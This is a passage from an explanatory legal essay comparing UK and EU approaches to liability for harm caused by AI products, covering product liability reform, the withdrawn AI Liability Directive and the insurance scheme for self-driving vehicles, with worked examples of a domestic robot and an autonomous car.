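Now suppose the family already owns a robot made by one company and downloads an AI system from another to control it. The robot injures the infant in the same way. Under the CPA 1987 the download is probably not a product, so its developer would not be strictly liable. The robot's maker could argue that the robot had no defect when it was supplied. Only the parent who paid for the download has a contract with the seller. The infant's remaining claim is in negligence, which fails if the developer took all reasonable care.

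Under the 2024 Directive and the Commission's proposals, the parents could sue the developer of the download on the same terms as the maker of the robot. Reform would therefore change the result much more for the second family than for the first, which already has a strict liability claim and would benefit mainly from changes to the rules on evidence.

Time limits could also bar either family's claim. In England, the ordinary three-year limit does not run against a child, but the ten-year long-stop does. If the parents bought the robot when the infant was born, the claim would expire at about the child's tenth birthday. The Directive and the Commission's proposals extend the long-stop to 25 years only for harm that stays hidden.

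### Whether AI can have a "defect"

Duffourc mainly argues, as Legal Theory Blog reports it, that AI products frustrate the usual test for defect because they show "behavior", while traditional products have static conditions. The law of negligence has standards for the behaviour of people and companies, but not for that of products.

The robot illustrates her point. An engineer can find the crack in a broken handlebar by comparing it with the design, but the robot's software may contain no comparable fault, even though it made a decision that turned out badly in one particular situation.

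Both the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 and the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive define a defect by the safety people are entitled to expect, and neither requires a physical flaw. Article 7 of the Directive also requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after sale. Where the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for instance by sending updates, the court can judge it as it was when that control ended, not just when it reached the market.

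This answers only part of the objection, because a court that finds people expect a robot to be safe still has to decide how safe. It could compare the robot with rival robots or with a careful human cleaner, or ask how many injuries per million hours the public should tolerate. Neither law specifies which test to use. A judge who asks what a competent robot would have done in that room is close to applying negligence to a machine. The Law Commission's promised framework for defect will have to address the choice of test to make AI claims more predictable.

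### Development risks, open-source software and cost

A producer can escape liability under the CPA 1987 by showing that it could not have been expected to discover the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Critics say this "development-risks" defence reintroduces negligence. The robot's makers would certainly raise it, since they tested the machine thoroughly and found no defect.

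The defence may be weaker for AI than it first appears. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when the suppliers knew that some blood was infected but could not tell which. The High Court held that the defence does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can detect it in the particular product. Developers know that AI systems sometimes misidentify objects and people. On that reasoning, the makers of the robot could not rely on the defence just because they had failed to find this particular error. A higher court might disagree, and a maker would have a better case if the type of failure were new.

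The argument for keeping the development risks defence is that companies cannot price or insure a risk that nobody knows about. The Directive keeps the defence but lets member states depart from it under certain conditions, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 rules. Under the Directive, the defence depends on what was known for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that still sends updates cannot rely on what was known at launch. The Law Commission would retain the defence, with whatever changes digital products require.

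Anyone may use and modify open-source software, and volunteers write much of it. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the defects this introduces, and the volunteers are not. But someone who downloads a free AI model directly and is harmed by it may have no company to sue. Making volunteers strictly liable would probably stop many of them from publishing, without producing defendants who could pay. The CPA 1987 already has a defence for people who supply a product outside business and without a view to profit. A large company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services is harder to classify, and it would be difficult to argue that it needs the same protection as a hobbyist.

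Stronger rights for claimants also raise developers' costs, which small companies may struggle to meet. Freshfields wrote that the revised Directive went "far further" than was needed to cover software, and that it shifted the balance towards claimants and their lawyers. The firm has a point, since the disclosure orders and presumptions apply to products such as ladders as well as to AI systems.

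Still, if the rules are left alone, the injured person bears the cost of an accident. British developers that sell in the EU will also have to meet the Directive's standard there, whatever Parliament does. The Law Commission argues that clearer rules help companies manage their risk, and Freshfields noted that the review's terms of reference make innovation a consideration. The Law Commission's proposals are more cautious than the Directive on presumptions, which may be a concession to concern about innovation. These criticisms predate the October proposals. Formal responses to the consultation are due by 14 January 2027.

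### The position in December 2026

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and at least one, Sweden, was set to miss the date. The Swedish government announced its bill on 15 October (Regeringskansliet, *Stärkt skydd för den som drabbas av skador från bristfälliga produkter*, 2026). The bill covers standalone software and financial loss from lost or corrupted data. The parliament's civil affairs committee backed it in November, with a vote planned for 25 November and a proposed start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so in a country that is late, an injured person may have to rely on the old national law in the meantime. Courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

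The old rules will also survive for years in countries that are on time, because they continue to govern products already on the market.

Northern Ireland's liability rules will differ from those in the rest of the UK. Part 1 of the CPA 1987 does not extend there, but a separate 1987 order contains similar rules. Under the Windsor Framework, the agreement that keeps some EU law on goods in force in Northern Ireland, the new Directive replaces the old one. Once Northern Ireland has implemented it, someone injured by a downloaded AI system could have a strict liability claim there, but probably not in England. The Law Commission's review is mainly about England and Wales, but according to Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU*, it will also consult people in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

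The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to legislate, so the difference in liability rules between Belfast and Liverpool is likely to last into 2028 at least.

Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reported that the government promised in the Budget of 28 October to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". The work will build on the Law Commission's review. The promise takes up one bullet point in a 166-page document, and it is not clear which department will lead or whether ministers want a right to sue, new statutory duties on software companies, or both.

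Product liability law would have to be extended considerably to cover the losses from cyberattacks. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, according to Martin, and much of the damage from such attacks is lost production and trade. Under the CPA 1987 and the Directive, individuals can claim for injury and for damage to their own property, and the Directive also covers damage to their private data. A carmaker could not claim for lost production under either, and nothing in the Commission's list of proposals would change that.

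## Two other designs: the withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the Automated Vehicles Act

Product liability compensates only some kinds of loss and requires a defect, which two other designs do not. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have kept fault as the basis of liability for AI and made it easier to prove. In Great Britain, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle first pays the victim of a crash and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

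### Fault with easier proof

The European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* (COM(2022) 496) in 2022, together with the proposal that became the 2024 Directive on product liability. Unlike the 2024 Directive, it would have helped any victim, including a company, to claim against anyone at fault for any loss that national law compensates. For example, a job applicant automatically rejected by a biased screening system might have used it against the employer.

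The European Commission wanted people harmed by AI to have the same protection as people harmed by other technology. Its proposal let each member state define fault and damage, and created no new right to sue. It also excluded harm that occurs when a person acts on an AI system's advice, because a court can trace that harm to the person's decision. This reasoning works badly for a patient whose doctor reasonably trusted an AI system's wrong diagnosis, because the patient would have had to prove the developer's fault without help from the directive.

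Article 3 dealt with access to evidence. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, requires companies to keep documentation and logs for "high-risk" systems, but the European Commission noted that it gives injured people no right to see them. Under Article 3, someone considering a claim would first have asked the system's provider or user for the evidence. If the company refused, a court could have ordered it to disclose the evidence, on much the same conditions as under the 2024 Directive. The court could also have ordered companies to preserve evidence.

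Article 3 would have let a claimant seek disclosure before suing anyone, which the disclosure rule in the 2024 Directive does not allow. This would have helped claimants facing a long supply chain, who must first find out who made the mistake. Once a claim had begun, the court could also have ordered a company that was not a defendant to disclose evidence, if the claimant had made every proportionate attempt to get it from the defendant. If a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant rebutted that presumption.

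Article 4 contained a second presumption, about causation. There are two causal links in a typical AI claim: the defendant's fault has to have influenced the system's output, and the output has to have caused the damage. Article 4 covered only the first link. The court would have presumed it if three conditions were met:

- The defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The claimant had to prove this, unless the court presumed it because the defendant had withheld evidence.
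- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

The Commission gave the example of someone who runs a system outside its permitted area of operation. If the damage occurs there, it is reasonably likely that the breach influenced the output. A company's failure to file documents with a regulator would not normally meet this test, because it is unlikely to have changed what the system did.

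A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system could have invoked the presumption only for breaches of certain AI Act requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. The presumption would not have applied if the provider showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For systems that were not high-risk, it would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. A private person who had merely switched on an AI product and used it as intended would not have faced the presumption. Any defendant could also have rebutted it, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

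### The robot under the proposal

Suppose the makers of the domestic robot had trained it on images that included almost no infants, in breach of a data quality requirement. Under the withdrawn directive, the parents would have had to prove the breach and that the robot's action injured their child, but not that better images would have prevented the accident. That last point is the "but for" question, which is hard to answer when a system is opaque. The UKJT suggested that English courts might reach a similar result by analogy with *Fairchild*. The directive would have put the rule in legislation and applied it beyond personal injury.

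In the Law Commission's version, however, the makers tested the robot thoroughly and followed every applicable standard, so there may be no fault to which the presumption could apply. If the robot counted as high-risk, the parents could have asked for the test records, but accurate records would probably have shown that the makers were careful. The parents' best argument would have been that a robot that mistakes a child for rubbish lacks an "appropriate level of accuracy", one of the listed AI Act requirements. But the court would have had to take the makers' risk management into account, and a single accident after an enormous number of tests without one is weak evidence of a breach.

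The parents would therefore probably have lost unless the makers had defied a court order. The proposal would have helped people who could identify a mistake but could not trace its effect through the software. It would have added nothing to existing law for harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

The European Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a post on a private international law blog, the formal withdrawal followed a Commission meeting on 16 July, and the official notice appeared on 6 October. Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back* quotes the Commission's stated reason, "No foreseeable agreement", and reports its promise to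 assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach.

This was a prediction, because the member states had held only preliminary discussions. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file records that governments' comments came out in October 2024, and that Poland was interested in continuing work on the proposal during its Council presidency in the first half of 2025. The Commission was still revising the text in 2024, and sent the member states and Parliament a version adapted to the final AI Act. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, this version would also have increased the responsibility of companies that deploy AI.

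The announcement followed the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the US vice president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation, and the timing led to speculation about outside pressure. *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an analysis on the academic law blog Verfassungsblog, accepted that American opposition might have influenced the Commission, but pointed out that the proposal's prospects had been poor before the summit. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported that the technology industry had also been pushing for simpler rules.

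The case for withdrawal was that the proposal had become unnecessary. Reed Smith thought that ordinary civil liability and the new product liability rules, which now cover software, should be enough. Parliament's internal market committee called the directive "premature and unnecessary" and asked the legal affairs committee, the lead committee on the file, to propose rejecting it. This argument is fairly strong for someone physically injured by a defective product. The 2024 Product Liability Directive has its own presumptions and does not require fault, so that person would seldom choose a harder claim that requires proving fault.

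It is weaker for those who cannot claim under the 2024 Directive, such as a company that loses money through another firm's careless use of AI, or a person who suffers discrimination but no injury. Bird & Bird reported that in July 2024 Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP, was concerned about overlap with the product liability rules but saw enough "loopholes" in them to proceed with the AI Liability Directive.

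Critics called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, while people in the industry hoped it would simplify the patchwork of regulation. That hope is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2022 argument that, without a directive, companies would face 27 different national regimes. Small companies without in-house lawyers would suffer most. But the directive would have only partly reduced this variation, because it let member states keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants.

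When the European Commission consulted in 2021 and 2022, consumer organisations and academic institutions were among the strongest supporters of EU action. They overwhelmingly agreed that victims needed help with the burden of proof. Businesses were more cautious and warned against reversing the burden completely, and the Commission chose rebuttable presumptions partly as a concession to them.

The dispute reopened in October 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist MEP, discussed the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. Incidents involving AI agents, some of them during testing, had intensified the debate. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended the withdrawal after MEPs called for the directive's revival. A few days later,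 Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, described a split among the parties that usually support the Commission's president.

Stanciuc reported a Green MEP's remark that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, but the 2024 Product Liability Directive already covers defective products like that. The incidents during testing are a better argument for reviving the AI Liability Directive. A developer can generally escape product liability by showing that it had not yet placed the product on the market or put it into service, so a person harmed by an experimental agent would usually have to prove fault.

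### Insurance for self-driving vehicles

Parliament took a different approach in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself, section 2 makes the insurer liable for the resulting death, injury or property damage. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective, only that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident.

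The person in the driving seat can claim too, whereas a driver injured in an ordinary crash can claim only if someone else was at fault. Section 2 does not cover damage to the vehicle itself, and the insurer's liability for damage to other property is capped. Some public bodies do not have to insure their vehicles, and the owner then pays instead.

The 2018 Act applies to vehicles on a list kept by the Secretary of State, but it does not regulate how they drive. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission reported on that problem in 2022. According to Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the Law Commission recommended that the rules on insurers' liability cover any vehicle authorised as having self-driving features, while those features are in use. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which had cross-party support, implements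 the two Commissions' recommendations, as Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?* explains.

Under the 2024 Act, the Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene. The principles for judging safety must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Parliament chose a human comparison for vehicles, although the Law Commission later doubted whether one would suit AI in general. Schedule 2 to the Act replaces the ministerial list with authorisation, so that the insurer's liability will apply whenever an authorised self-driving feature is engaged.

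Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances. If a vehicle can travel without anyone on board able to take over, the Act also provides for a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company could therefore be responsible for how a driverless taxi drives, and another for dealing with a breakdown when a passenger is inside.

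The 2024 Act also protects the "user-in-charge", the person who is in a position to take control but is not driving, from criminal liability for the way the vehicle drives itself. The protection ends if the vehicle has properly asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, illegal parking if the person leaves the vehicle there, or the person's own condition. Someone too drunk to drive, for example, can still commit an offence by sitting in the driving seat. The immunity does not affect the victim's claim for compensation.

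### A crash that nobody can explain

Suppose the 2024 Act is fully in force and a car is driving itself through a town while its owner reads in the driving seat. The car turns across a cyclist's path and breaks her leg. The logs show that the self-driving feature was on, but engineers cannot work out why it turned the car.

The cyclist claims against the car's insurer. She has to prove that the car was driving itself, that it at least partly caused the accident, and that she was injured. A witness and the logs may be enough. The reason for the turn is irrelevant at this stage, because under section 2 of the 2018 Act it matters only that the car caused the accident. The parents of the infant injured by the robot could prove the equivalent facts, but they would also have to persuade a court that the robot was defective or its makers were careless.

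The insurer may reduce the payment if the cyclist was partly to blame, for instance by riding at night without lights. It cannot refuse to pay her because the owner failed to install a safety-critical update, but it can then recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows. If the owner had been hurt instead, the policy could have excluded his claim for the same failure, provided he knew or should have known that the update was safety-critical.

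Once a judgment or settlement has fixed the amount, section 5 lets the insurer pursue anyone else who would have been liable to the cyclist. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains that this right depends on existing common law and product liability. The insurer must therefore show, as the cyclist would have had to, that the manufacturer was negligent or that the car was defective under the CPA 1987. If the fault lay in software that the car downloaded after its sale, the insurer would face the same obstacles under that Act as the family that downloaded its robot's AI system.

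An insurer is better able to bring such a claim than an injured cyclist, because it can pay for experts and compare many crashes involving the same model. Under the 2024 Act, the Secretary of State can also require self-driving companies to share data with insurers. But if the cause remains unknown, the insurer may recover nothing. The insurer and, through premiums, its customers then bear the loss. The manufacturer may pay little directly, although insurers can charge more to cover a model that crashes often.

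The authorised company could still face regulatory action. The 2024 Act treats a vehicle as committing a traffic infraction if its driving would have been an offence by a person in control, judged without knowing anything about that person's state of mind. The Secretary of State could then fine the company or issue a "redress notice" requiring it to compensate road users. Anyone owed a payment under the notice could enforce it as a debt. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* presents these notices as a second source of compensation alongside insurance, but the cyclist could not insist on one because the Secretary of State decides whether to issue it.

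### How much of the scheme is in force

The insurer's liability under the 2018 Act has been in force since April 2021, but most of what the 2024 Act adds is not yet in force. The official text of the 2024 Act, updated to 12 June 2026, still marked all of Part 1, which contains authorisation and operator licensing, as "prospective". The UK government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. The immunity for users-in-charge applies only in an authorised vehicle, so nobody can benefit from it yet.

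Parts of the Automated Vehicles Act are now in force. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving equipment and its software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses began on 15 May, and that from 7 January 2027 companies may not market a vehicle as "driverless" or "self-driving" unless the government has listed or authorised it. The government consulted until 9 September on its draft safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve before it can authorise any vehicle.

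Lewis (2026) reported in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that Uber and the British company Wayve launched autonomous rides in London in September 2026, but with drivers on board. If those drivers have to monitor the road, the cars are not "driving themselves" under the 2018 Act, and the ordinary rules on motor accidents apply. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that no European city yet had a fully driverless passenger service. Operators hoped to start one in London before the end of the year, but they need a government permit and Transport for London's consent.

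Until the 2024 amendments take effect, a person hit by a driverless car can bring the simple claim under the 2018 Act only if the Secretary of State had already listed the car. Otherwise the victim has to rely on negligence and product liability. Section 2 also excludes private cars that lack the insurance the law requires.

### Extending the idea to other AI

If owners of domestic robots had to carry similar insurance, the infant's parents would only have to prove that the robot hurt their child while working by itself. The EU has considered a similar scheme. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for certain AI technologies, and the European Commission later consulted on combining strict liability with compulsory insurance. Members of the public, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported the combination. Most business respondents thought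 strict liability disproportionate, although smaller companies were more sympathetic than large ones.

These proposals would have made the operator liable, with insurance to guarantee payment, whereas Britain's 2018 Act makes the insurer itself liable. For most victims the result would be similar. The European Commission decided to wait, partly because AI products that could endanger the public were "not yet widely available on the market". It planned to reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after member states had implemented the AI Liability Directive, but the directive's withdrawal ended that plan. Its reason for waiting is also less convincing now that several American and Chinese cities have driverless passenger services.

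In Britain, the UKJT accepted that the lack of an AI-specific liability regime creates legal uncertainty, as SCL reported in January 2026. The UKJT responded by explaining the existing law, whereas the proposals in the Law Commission's 2026 consultation would widen product liability.

Domestic robots are probably the easiest case for extending the scheme. They are physical objects that someone could register and insure, and if one injured a child, that would plainly be an accident. Insurers would have much less experience of pricing cover for robots than for cars, and compulsory cover might make early models expensive. Software that screens job applicants or recommends loans is harder to fit into the scheme. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car should obviously be compensated, but a bank may have good reasons to refuse a loan. Proving that the software caused the refusal would not show that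 the applicant deserved compensation, so a court would still need some test of whether the decision was wrong.
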